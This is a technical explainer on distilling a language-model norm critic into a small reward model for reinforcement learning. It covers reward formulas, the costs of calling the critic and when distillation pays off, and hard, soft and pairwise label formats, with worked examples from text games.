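# Distilling language-model norm judgments into small reward models for reinforcement learning

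## What is a language-model norm critic, and why would anyone replace it with a smaller model?

A language-model norm critic is a language model prompted to judge whether a learning agent's action breaks a social or moral norm. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. Developers can include the critic's verdict in the reward, so that theft or cruelty lowers it even in an environment whose own scoring ignores them. But a training run may need hundreds of thousands of verdicts, and producing each one with a large language model is slow and expensive. One remedy is distillation, in which developers collect a sample of the critic's verdicts, train a small classifier on them, and use the classifier to supply the reward from then on.

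### One step of a text game

An agent playing a text adventure might be in a guardroom where a guard sleeps with a key on his belt and a locked door leads north. The state is that description plus whatever the agent carries. The agent enters a command, such as "take key from guard", which is the action. The game returns a new description and perhaps some points, which are the reward. The agent's rule for choosing a command in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the whole game, including rewards that come many commands later.

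If most of the game lies behind the door, the points there will teach the agent to take the key. The score takes no account of whose key it was. This is common in real games. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, annotated the source code of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading game company of the 1980s, and found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert walkthroughs were immoral by their labels. (People wrote those labels, not a language model.)

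A norm critic supplies the missing term. Write r_task for the game's own reward, c for the critic's verdict on the step (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise) and λ for a positive weight. The combined reward is

r = r_task − λ·c

Suppose the theft leads to 10 points, while an honest way through the door, such as doing the guard a favour, is worth 6 after accounting for the extra turns. The agent will steal if 10 − λ is more than 6, so the penalty weight λ must be above 4 for it to do the favour instead. But if λ is very large, a critic that wrongly flags one harmless command can keep the agent out of a whole region of the game.

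Hendrycks and colleagues used a version of this in one experiment, subtracting a constant 0.5 from the reward for every immoral action. The formula also appears in *NormGym* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a benchmark in which a newcomer joins a simulated community with a hidden rule. The environment issues the sanction from a programmed rule, without a language model. Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by observable sanctions. The definition doesn't require the norm to be sensible, and their 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of test episodes when the prompt stated the norm, and in 44.0% when the model had to infer the norm from other agents' behaviour and sanctions. This suggests that a critic's prompt should state the norm, although the experiment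 measured conduct rather than judgment.

An agent can also use verdicts without subtracting a penalty from its reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a method by Neufeld that keeps separate running estimates of each action's expected reward and expected violations. The agent rules out actions whose expected violations exceed a limit, then takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward. This avoids deciding how much reward a violation should cancel out, but the method still needs something to detect violations.

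A norm critic takes a step as input and returns a verdict on it. Readers who know reinforcement learning may confuse it with the critic in actor-critic methods, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current state so that the algorithm can make its updates less noisy (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A norm critic is closer to the "moral judge" of *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a function that takes a state and an action and returns the obligation that the agent should have followed, with the reason for it. The function need not return something for every step. Either a human or a prompted language model can serve as the judge.

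### The first critics in the reward loop

The early experiments with prompted critics used models that are now several generations old. Their accuracy figures are outdated, but their designs and some of their failures are still instructive.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 to provide the reward in three kinds of game. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a text version of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this behaviour met the objective. A simple parser turned the reply into a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the objectives were preferences rather than norms. In a negotiation game, where two players divide books, hats and balls, GPT-3 judged whether the agent had bargained in a given style, such as stubborn or competitive. The objective in the Ultimatum Game was closer to a norm. In that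 game, one player proposes a split of some money, and the other may refuse it and leave both with nothing. GPT-3 judged whether the agent refused the splits that a user with a particular sense of fairness would refuse.

| Game | GPT-3's verdicts correct | Trained agent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% | 90% |
| Matrix games (two players, four outcomes) | 61% | 88% |
| Negotiation | 90% | 80% |

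In the matrix games, the agent did much better than the verdicts that trained it, because Kwon and colleagues counted GPT-3's reply as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, while the agent only had to choose one good outcome. A critic's error rate therefore doesn't carry over directly to the policy.

The negotiation game shows the opposite problem. Kwon and colleagues trained a small supervised baseline model on the same three examples that GPT-3 had in its prompt. For the "versatile" style (never making the same proposal twice), this model labelled about as accurately as GPT-3 but trained a much worse agent. It answered "no" 96% of the time, which scored well because "no" was correct in about 70% of cases, but an agent learns very little from a reward that is almost always zero. Kwon and colleagues also estimated that the small model would need hundreds more labelled examples to match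 GPT-3, which is a lot to ask of a user but a modest number for a language model to label.

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, had GPT-3.5 rate events in small grid worlds from −10 (most undesired) to 10 and used the ratings in the agent's reward. In the first world, a vase stood on the shortest path to the goal. An agent without the ratings ran into it 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes, and the agent with them never did. In another world, the agent avoided taking a shower or changing clothes when the prompt described a public place, but did both when the prompt described a private one. Wang also asked 15 people to rate the study's five events. GPT-3.5's ratings were at or near theirs except for eating in public, which GPT-3.5 rated as eating in a restaurant, while some of the people were thinking of public transport.

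Wang's remaining world offered two routes, one through ten vases and one through a person whom the agent would kill. GPT-3.5 rated each broken vase at −3 and a killing at −10, so the vases totalled −30 and the summed reward favoured the killing. Neither rating is absurd alone, but because the scale stops at −10, several smaller harms can outweigh a death. Wang fixed this by showing GPT-3.5 pairs of whole trajectories, asking which was better, and raising the value of the actions in the preferred one. The agent then stopped taking the lethal route. The grid worlds are tiny, and this is a demonstration more than a test, but the failure is general. A critic's ratings can be defensible step by step and still add up to a terrible total, and a small model that copied those ratings faithfully would reproduce the same total.

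Developers still use critics directly. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the model in training as its own critic, grading written answers instead of game moves. The method prompts the model to judge whether an answer meets stated moral criteria, then compares the probabilities it assigns to YES and NO. The reward is 2.5 for a clear YES, −1 for a detected violation, and −0.5 for anything uncertain.

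### Paying once for the verdicts

When a critic has only a few distinct cases to judge, as in a grid world with five events, its answers can be collected beforehand. For the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues sent GPT-3 the 50 evaluation proposals in a batch, saved the replies and used them as the reward. This doesn't work for a text game, because most steps bring a description that will never recur word for word, so nobody can list the cases in advance.

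The number of verdicts also grows quickly. *PAIR* (2026) puts a typical production-style training run for language-model agents at about 1,500 reward computations per training step, or some 770,000 over 500 steps. In the position paper *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) regard calling a language model at every timestep as prohibitive and name small reward models trained on language-model labels as one alternative. Even a lighter language model helps. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a more efficient grader cut the reward stage from about 60 seconds per training step to 18, though it graded the quality of answers rather than norms.

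Distillation goes further than a table of saved replies, because the small model also gives verdicts on steps the critic never saw. The developer pays for a sample of labels, fits the small model to them with one of several training losses, and uses it for the rest of the run. Spreading a single expense over many later uses is called amortisation. If, for illustration, 10,000 labels were enough for a run of 770,000 verdicts, the critic would produce one label for every 77 verdicts the policy uses. The number of labels a norm actually needs has to be found by experiment.

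### Agreement, accuracy and two sources of error

Agreement and accuracy are easy to confuse. Agreement is the share of steps on which the distilled model gives the same verdict as the critic, and accuracy is the share on which the distilled model's verdict matches the norm. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction for classifiers in general, calling the two measures fidelity and generalization. It also shows that two models can agree often simply because both are usually right. If three independently trained models are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of cases, the first can agree with the third on at most 60% of cases, while the second must agree with it on at least 70%, even though neither is a copy of the third.

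Agreement with the critic is also much easier to measure than accuracy, because a developer needs only a few more calls to the critic. To measure accuracy, someone has to decide what the norm requires, which is simple when a programmer wrote the rule but much harder for norms about eating in public.

Let f be the distilled model's score for a step, T the critic's score and N the correct score under the norm, with 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted act. Then

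f − N = (f − T) + (T − N)

The first bracket is the copying error. The second is the critic's own mistake, which becomes an inherited error when the distilled model repeats it.

The critic's error and the small model's copying error can add up or cancel. Stealing the guard's key is a violation, so N = 1. If the critic gives it 0.7, perhaps because the guard is an enemy, and the small model gives it 0.4, each error is −0.3 and the total is −0.6. With a cut-off at 0.5, the small model misses a theft that the critic would have caught. If the guard has offered the key, taking it is not a violation, so N = 0. A critic that reacts to the word "take" might give it 0.6 and the small model 0.1. The copying error of −0.5 then cancels most of the critic's error of 0.6, so the small model is right only because it copied the critic inaccurately.

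Suppose a critic gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right on 90% of steps, and a small model matches its verdicts on 90% of steps. The small model's accuracy could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if the small model differs from the critic only on steps the critic got right, and 100% if it differs on exactly the steps the critic got wrong, because reversing a wrong yes-or-no verdict gives the right one.

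A distilled model will almost certainly disagree with its teacher sometimes. Stanton and colleagues got over 99% agreement when they distilled a small network for handwritten digits into one with the same architecture, but agreement was much lower for a larger network on harder images, even though the student again had its teacher's architecture. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that agreement always fell short of 100%. Higher agreement also doesn't reliably mean better performance. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak link between the two.

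A student model might average away its teacher's mistakes. *LLMaAA* (2023) found small models that outperformed the language model whose labels they were trained on. Its simplified explanation is that a model fitted to many labels learns the more frequent answer, which is the correct one if the labeller is right more often than not, but this works only if the labeller's errors are random.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests which of a grader's mistakes pass to the model trained on its judgments. Yue and Vance trained language models to answer factual questions or abstain, with various graders supplying the reward. They measured factual correctness, and the learner was the policy itself, not a distilled reward model. One artificial grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. The model trained with it learned those mistakes on the training questions,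 but on new questions its wrong answers earned reward only at the rate of chance. Mistakes about a whole kind of question did carry over to new questions. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model it trained then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions that were not in the training set. When Yue and Vance removed another judge from the loop and replayed its saved rejections, the same refusals appeared. Similarly, if a norm critic habitually excused theft from enemies, a small model trained on its labels would probably learn the excuse as a rule.

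A second language model is a weak check on this kind of error. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. The three averaged 92% accuracy on a general benchmark but 71% on pairs from a safety dataset. Their mistakes overlapped so much that on the safety pairs they provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 judges. A majority vote on those pairs was 68% accurate, slightly worse than the average single judge. A model's consistency with itself is no better a check. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), in which a model's judgments of its own moral arguments supplied the reward, concludes that training can raise consistency without improving moral judgment. A developer needs some trusted labels from outside the critic to find inherited errors.

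Whether replacing the critic is worthwhile depends on three questions. How much time and compute does it take to run the critic at every step? How much accuracy does the small model lose near the norm boundary, where a small change of context, such as the guard having lent the player the key last week, reverses the verdict? And since training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, is it easier for the policy to find forbidden actions that the small model allows than ones that the critic would allow?

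## What does it cost to ask the critic at every step?

Asking the critic costs money, adds latency and affects throughput, and any one of these can be a problem on its own. The price of a call depends mainly on how many tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes. Latency is the wait between sending a question and receiving its answer. Throughput is how much work the whole training system does in a given time. High latency doesn't have to mean low throughput, because the system can send many questions at once. If it keeps k calls in progress and each takes L seconds, it receives k/L verdicts per second.

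### The bill for one training run

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports its annotation costs in unusual detail. In that study, language-model agents learned household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. After each attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap commercial model, read the whole trajectory and marked which parts of the task each action had achieved, undone or repaired. It judged task progress rather than norms, but a norm critic would read much the same material and also return a short structured answer, so its costs should be similar.

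A prompt was about 7,000 tokens long and a reply between 110 and 1,200, with a median latency of 16 seconds. A training step of 128 trajectories therefore used about 0.9 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens. Chen and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $0.2 per step, or $40 for a run of 200 steps. At that rate, one call cost about $0.0016. The mid-2026 rates in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, give a similar cost of $0.18 per step.

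The $40 is an upper bound. In the ALFWorld runs with the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the language model read only the failed attempts, so the number of calls per step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved.

The delay these calls add to each step depends on how many run at once. At 16 seconds each, 128 calls would take 34 minutes in sequence, a little over four minutes if run eight at a time, and about as long as the slowest call if all run together. Chen and colleagues ran eight at a time in some early runs and measured 1,259 seconds (about 21 minutes) per training step. They attribute this to a queue at the provider's overloaded servers, not to the annotation work itself.

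### A replacement that saved six seconds

Chen and colleagues also trained a replacement annotator by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 23,498 of the annotations. They served it on one Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU and compared two ALFWorld runs that differed only in which model answered the annotation calls. A training step took 512 seconds with the original annotator and 506 seconds with the distilled one.

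The distilled model replaced the original without lowering the agent's best success rate, which was 92.2% with the distilled model and 89.1% with the original. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the evaluation. The distilled model saved little time because annotation wasn't the bottleneck. About 75% of each step was spent generating the policy's actions. The remaining 128 seconds or so covered annotation, policy updates and everything else, so even an instant annotator could not have shortened the step by more than a quarter. The timings come from shared machines and a shared annotation service, and Chen and colleagues warn that they are not a controlled speed test. The six-second saving is therefore imprecise, but the true saving is unlikely to be large.

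The replacement was also small only by comparison. It still had to process the 7,000-token prompts, and the H100 handled 61 to 109 of those a minute, depending on the output format, so 128 trajectories take 70 to 126 seconds of GPU time. With short prompts, it handled about 627 calls a minute. A classifier that takes only the current description and the proposed action as input would need even less compute, though it could have saved little more time in this run.

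### Which limit binds

In a fast simulator, throughput decides the matter. A language model could label no more than about 0.04% of the steps when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, trained agents on the dungeon game NetHack for two billion steps in 19 to 20 hours. Suppose a developer wanted a verdict on every one of those steps and had one H100 answering short prompts at Chen and colleagues' rate:

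2,000,000,000 ÷ 627 per minute ≈ 3.2 million minutes ≈ 6 years

With 7,000-token prompts, the run would take 35 to 62 years. Finishing in 20 hours would take about 2,700 GPUs even with the short prompts. A commercial service would also be too slow. DeepSeek limits V4-Flash to 2,500 simultaneous calls, according to its price list. At 16 seconds per call, that allows 156 verdicts a second, and the run would take five months. Short prompts would bring faster answers, but even a tenfold speedup would leave the run at two weeks. In this setting, the developer has to distil the critic, label a tiny fraction of the steps, or find a reward that needs no language model.

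Language-model agents act far more slowly, which gives the critic time to keep up, but the extra load can still be substantial. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching, with the 117-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b judging whether each round of search was useful and soundly reasoned. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours, which better reflect the cost, increased by 66% (from 35.2 to 58.5).

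Some of the waiting comes from how the work is scheduled. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer and judges whether they completed their tasks, found that most of the training overhead, beyond the time the agent and its environment need for their own work, was spent waiting for the judge. It compares judging only after a trajectory ends with judging while the agent is still acting. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest annotating one batch while the policy generates the next. A developer whose runs are slow should probably try this kind of overlap first, since it leaves the critic's verdicts unchanged.

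A deployed agent that must check each action before taking it can't shorten the wait by running calls in parallel, because its next move depends on the verdict. ALFWorld allows up to 50 actions per task, so if each needed a 16-second check, the agent would spend over 13 minutes waiting. Checking one action should take less time than annotating a whole trajectory, but even two seconds per action is noticeable in a conversation and too slow for a robot about to knock over a vase. Providers sell faster responses, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for its flagship model, lists a "Fast mode" at twice the normal price. A small classifier running beside the agent avoids both the network and the provider's queue, which is a good reason to distil for this use even if it saves no money.

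### When distillation pays for itself

Let N be the number of verdicts that training needs, c_T the price of one call to the critic and c_S the price of one call to the distilled model. Asking the critic every time costs N·c_T. To distil, the developer buys n labels from the critic, spends F on training the small model, and then pays c_S for each verdict, a total of n·c_T + F + N·c_S. Distillation is cheaper when

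N > (n·c_T + F) / (c_T − c_S)

At the cost per verdict in Chen and colleagues' run (c_T = $0.0016), n = 20,000 labels cost $32. With an assumed fixed cost F of $50, the developer spends $82 before using the small model. If the small model costs nothing to run (c_S = 0), the developer breaks even after 51,250 verdicts. If c_S is $0.00002, that rises to about 52,000.

Asking for one verdict per trajectory takes far fewer calls than asking at every step. The run had 200 training steps of 128 trajectories, so it needed at most 25,600 calls. The 23,498 labels that Chen and colleagues used would cost about $38 at the ALFWorld price, nearly as much as the $40 run they were meant to make cheaper. That cost is recovered only if several runs share the distilled model.

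Calling the critic once per action easily exceeds the break-even point for distillation. Chen and colleagues' counts of rewarded actions imply about 17 actions per trajectory, or some 440,000 verdicts over the run, which would cost about $700 at $0.0016 each. But a question about a single action needs a much shorter prompt. If each verdict cost a tenth as much, break-even would rise to 332,500 verdicts, and distillation would save only about $17. *PAIR* describes a production-style run of 770,000 reward computations. At the full price, using the critic for that run would cost about $1,230, compared with $82 for distilling it.

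The formula counts calls, but one call can return many verdicts. Chen and colleagues' annotator marked every action in a trajectory after reading it once, at about a hundredth of a cent per action. There is therefore much less reason to distill when rewards can be assigned after the attempt ends.

The assumptions about F and c_S favor distillation. F = $50 might cover computing time for a small model, but not a day of an engineer's time. At F = $1,000, distillation breaks even at 645,000 verdicts. And c_S is close to zero only if the small model is tiny or shares hardware the developer already has. At an assumed $2 an hour, reserving an H100 for the distilled 8B model through 200 steps of 506 seconds would cost $56, more than the commercial annotator it replaced.

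### Prices in 2026

If c_S is close to zero, the formula reduces to N > n + F/c_T. As the critic gets more expensive, the break-even N falls towards n, the number of labels, and distillation becomes easier to justify.

Prices moved a lot in both directions during the year. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, by roughly 80% at the end of July. By early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4-Flash at about three times its earlier input price during peak hours, and at half price at other times. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* listed a version of the same model for less than DeepSeek had charged in the summer. At the expensive end, OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra.

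The table applies these prices to the token counts of the ALFWorld run, with one call per trajectory, n = 20,000, F = $50 and c_S = 0. (Its second row differs from the worked example because Chen and colleagues rounded $0.18 per step up to $0.2.)

| Critic | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of 200 steps | Break-even, in verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, hosted by Doubleword | $0.09 / $0.18 | $23 | 74,700 |
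| V4-Flash, DeepSeek, mid-2026 | $0.14 / $0.28 | $36 | 55,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $84 | 35,200 |
| V4-Flash, DeepSeek, early September, peak hours | $0.44 / $1.32 | $132 | 29,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3,800 | 20,300 |

The figures are approximate because different models split text into tokens differently. A critic that writes out its reasoning would cost more, since those tokens count as output. With Astra, distillation is cheaper even if the critic would otherwise give only one verdict per trajectory, but 20,000 labels alone would cost nearly $3,000, so the developer would save only about a fifth of the bill. The developer's larger choice is whether the norm needs a critic a hundred times as expensive as V4-Flash, which can't be decided from prices alone.

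A provider can also retire a hosted critic during a training run. On 10 September, DeepSeek retired V4-Flash and temporarily redirected requests for it to its successor, V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). A run using V4-Flash that day could have switched critics partway through without any change to the developer's code. Using a distilled model or a privately hosted copy of an open model avoids this problem.

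### Cheaper ways to use the critic

Developers can often make each of the critic's verdicts cheaper without training anything. The saving depends on the technique, and one of the best-known discounts favours distillation instead.

OpenAI's Batch API halves the price of requests that can wait up to 24 hours. Reinforcement learning can't use this discount for its rewards, because each batch must be scored before the next one starts. Labels for a distilled model can wait overnight, and in the worked example, getting them at half price lowers the break-even point from 51,250 verdicts to 41,250.

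Prompt caching is a serious alternative to distillation. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text, and a norm critic's prompt can begin with the same statement of the norm every time. In mid-2026, DeepSeek charged $0.0028 per million tokens for such input, a fiftieth of its normal price. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for Astra, plus a 25% surcharge when it first stores the text. If a critic reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and 200 tokens about the current action, caching at DeepSeek's prices cuts the input cost of a call from $0.00031 to about $0.00003. Caching saves much less when most of the prompt is a long trajectory that the provider has not processed before.

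Having the critic give shorter answers also saves time. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) timed several ways of judging whether 200 solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Qwen3-8B took 360 seconds to grade them on a rating scale but 49 seconds to give single-token verdicts. Llama3.1-8B took 1,098 and 53 seconds. A trained classifier with 6.7 billion parameters took 56 seconds, so a distilled model of about the critic's size may save no time over a critic that answers with one token.

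Some norms don't need a language model for every verdict. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) had a language model write 80 small programs that compare two answers for quality, then used them to relabel 20,000 pairs at about a fiftieth of what GPT-4 would have cost. Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher on an outside benchmark than those trained on GPT-4's. Programs should suit a norm such as "never enter the vault", which depends on facts the environment records. They are less promising when the verdict depends on whether the guard meant his remark as permission.

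A developer can also use a small model for most verdicts and keep the critic for the doubtful ones. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used this approach to judge the quality of written responses. Each training batch required 1,536 comparisons, and the system sent between 6% and 18% of them to DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that reasons before it answers. At the provider's limit of 200 requests a minute, sending every comparison would have taken nearly eight minutes per batch. The largest share sent was 276 requests, which needed less than a minute and a half.

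## How are the critic's labels turned into a small norm model?

The developer first chooses which of the agent's steps to label, writes a prompt for the critic, decides how much context the small model will see, and collects the labels. The developer then trains the small model on these labels and calibrates its outputs so that, for example, about 60% of steps scored 0.6 are violations. Finally, the developer chooses a rule for turning each output into reward, often with a threshold.

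### Choosing steps and context

The simplest source of steps to label is the agent's own play. Most of those steps are harmless, so most labels in a random sample would go to actions like opening doors and reading notes. A developer can add steps that seem more likely to violate a norm, such as every command containing "take" or "attack". They should also set aside a random sample for calibration, because the enriched sample doesn't reflect how common violations are.

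In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained norm classifiers for MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with labels for deception, theft, killing and other violations. The labels came from crowdworkers rather than a language model, and Mujtaba and colleagues discarded records on which the crowdworkers had reached no consensus. This makes the training data cleaner, but disputed cases make up much of the norm boundary, so the predictions of a small model trained without them are guesses there.

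Even a large sample covers very little of what the agent may do later. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model must score many states that were not in its training data. They add that its scores can change a lot when only the wording changes. Including the same step in several wordings may therefore be worth the extra labels.

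The small model usually gets less context than the critic. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers read up to 1,000 tokens, whereas the annotator in Chen and colleagues' household experiment had 7,000-token prompts. Suppose the guard sometimes lends the player the key early in the game, but the classifier's input covers only the current room. Stealing the key and using it with permission then produce the same input. If 60% of the labels for that input are violations, the classifier's best output is 0.6, even if the critic could label every case with certainty because its prompt included the whole history. More labels won't fix this, so the developer has to lengthen the input or add the missing fact, for instance in a line listing what other characters have lent the player.

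### Getting a probability from the critic

The prompt contains the norm, the situation, the proposed action, and an instruction to give a one-token verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so if the provider reveals these probabilities, a developer can recover the model's confidence as well as its answer. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the morals and values they express, takes the probability of the chosen answer, looks for the opposite answer among the 20 likeliest tokens, and rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.48 and "no" has 0.32, the rescaled probability of a violation is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.32) = 0.6. If the opposite answer isn't among the 20, the chosen answer gets a probability of 1.

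Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used token probabilities to compare pairs of responses, and described training a reward model on such labels as a form of distillation. They had the labelling model write out its reasoning, appended that to the prompt, and then read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". The reasoning consistently brought the labels closer to human preferences, while worked examples and detailed instructions helped only on some tasks. The order of the responses also affected the labels, especially with smaller labelling models, so they labelled every pair in both orders and averaged the results, a precaution that is still easy to take with newer models.

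### What a hard label discards

Suppose the player takes the sleeping guard's key after the guard has said "help yourself", perhaps meaning the soup, and the critic is 60% sure that this is a violation. A hard label records y = 1. A soft label keeps y = 0.6. Both can use the same loss, cross-entropy, where p is the small model's output and the logarithm is natural:

L = −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

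With the hard label, an output of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 and an output of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the losses for the same outputs are 0.67 and 1.85, and the loss is lowest at p = 0.6. The lowest loss isn't zero because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the loss includes the label's entropy, which training can't reduce.

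The hard label gives this step the same value as a stabbing that the critic scores at 0.99. It also exaggerates differences near the 0.5 threshold, since 0.51 and 0.49 become 1 and 0. If the provider hides the probabilities, the developer can ask the critic ten times with random sampling on, at ten times the price, and train on all ten replies. Six yeses and four noes average to 0.6.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compared hard and soft labels on cases where human annotators disagreed, using the annotators' split as the soft label. On disputed questions about whether one sentence follows from another, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On difficult images, accuracy didn't change significantly, but the model's probabilities moved closer to the annotators' split.

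A language model's probabilities are a rougher guide than a panel of people. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that among texts a model gave the same label, higher probabilities went with more agreement from human annotators, so it recommends storing the full probabilities. But statistical analyses based on the raw probabilities were consistently better than those based on hard labels only after they were corrected with human labels. A critic's 0.6 is therefore informative, but it may not be an accurate probability. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) argues for mixing hard and soft labels, but it studied text-generating models, and the advantage may not carry over to a classifier.

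### Scores and pairs

A yes-or-no label doesn't show that killing someone is worse than stealing their key. Hendrycks and colleagues' game annotations also record each act's severity, and a critic can return a severity score. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) uses a graded score directly in the reward, without distillation. Its agents play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades an agent's moral reasoning from 0 to 4, and the agent's reward is its game payoff plus half that grade.

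A small model can learn to copy a score s by minimising the squared error, (f − s)², where f is its output. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* notes that getting the score as text is slow and that software sometimes can't parse it. Lee and colleagues instead took the probability of each number on the scale and computed the weighted average. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, a critic that is 60% sure of a violation might give scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, for an average of 1.3. This average is a reasonable basis for a penalty, but it doesn't show whether the act was certainly a minor offence or possibly a serious one.

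For pairwise labels, the critic compares two steps, a and b, and picks the worse one. The small model gives each a violation score v, and the Bradley-Terry model converts the gap into a probability:

P(a is worse than b) = σ(v_a − v_b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If the critic picks a, the loss is −log σ(v_a − v_b), which keeps shrinking as the gap grows. If the critic is only 60% sure of a, cross-entropy with a target of 0.6 is lowest at a gap of 0.41. A developer who stores the soft preference can threshold it later to get the hard one, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) observes, but can't recover the soft preference if only the hard one was stored.

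Each format gives the small model a different target for the 60% case:

| Label | Loss | Best output |
|---|---|---|
| Hard verdict, 1 | −log p | 1 |
| Soft verdict, 0.6 | −0.6·log p − 0.4·log(1 − p) | 0.6 |
| Average severity, 1.3 | (f − 1.3)² | 1.3 |
| Hard preference, a is worse | −log σ(v_a − v_b) | As large a gap as possible |
| Soft preference, 60% for a | −0.6·log σ(v_a − v_b) − 0.4·log σ(v_b − v_a) | A gap of 0.41 |

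Pairwise labels alone are a poor fit for most norms. They teach the model only the gaps between scores, and adding 100 to every score leaves those gaps unchanged, so no particular score marks where violations begin. In many pairs, neither item is worse. When Lee and colleagues evaluated harmlessness, they had people rate responses one at a time because so many were equally safe that ranking them was difficult. Most pairs of steps in a text game would be hard to rank for the same reason. Pairs are more useful for deciding which of two violations is worse, or for comparing whole trajectories, as Wang did when the summed ratings favoured a killing.

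### Which labels train a better model?

*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several label formats using the same teachers and student. It measured the quality of chatbot responses, not compliance with norms. GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B labeled responses to 10,000 instructions, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model. The table gives the student's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known.

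| Training signal | GPT-4o as teacher | Qwen3-14B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Hard preferences | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| Soft preferences | 71.6% | 72.5% |
| Individual scores | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Gap between two scores | 72.7% | 75.7% |
| Student writes a critique, then scores | 64.2% | 68.1% |
| Teacher's critique added to the input | 75.4% | 78.0% |
| Full RM-Distiller method | 79.5% | 80.2% |

Soft preferences improved on hard ones by only about a point, while scores added two to four. The full method starts from the teacher's score gaps and trains the student to match their size as well as their direction. But with GPT-4o as the teacher, the largest improvement came from changing the examples. The teacher explains what is wrong with a rejected response, then fixes it with as few edits as possible. The two versions are nearly identical except for the fault, so the student can't tell them apart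 by length or formatting. Training on these pairs added 4.1 points with GPT-4o and 3.0 with Qwen3-14B.

When Zhou and colleagues asked the teacher to score such similar responses without further help, it often gave ties. They got clearer gaps by adding the original response's score and the explanation of its faults to the prompt, then discarded pairs whose scores were still too close. The final component trains the student to generate the teacher's responses as well as score them, which is meant to preserve the student's general knowledge of language. This component added 2.7 and 1.5 points.

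The plain method can also make the student more susceptible to superficial features such as length. On a test of resistance to such features, the student scored 44.4% before training, 30.0% after training on GPT-4o's hard preferences, and 57.5% with the full method. Hard preferences also did badly with little data. With 1,000 instructions and GPT-4o as the teacher, they produced a model that scored at chance level on RewardBench (50.3%), compared with 76.1% for the full method.

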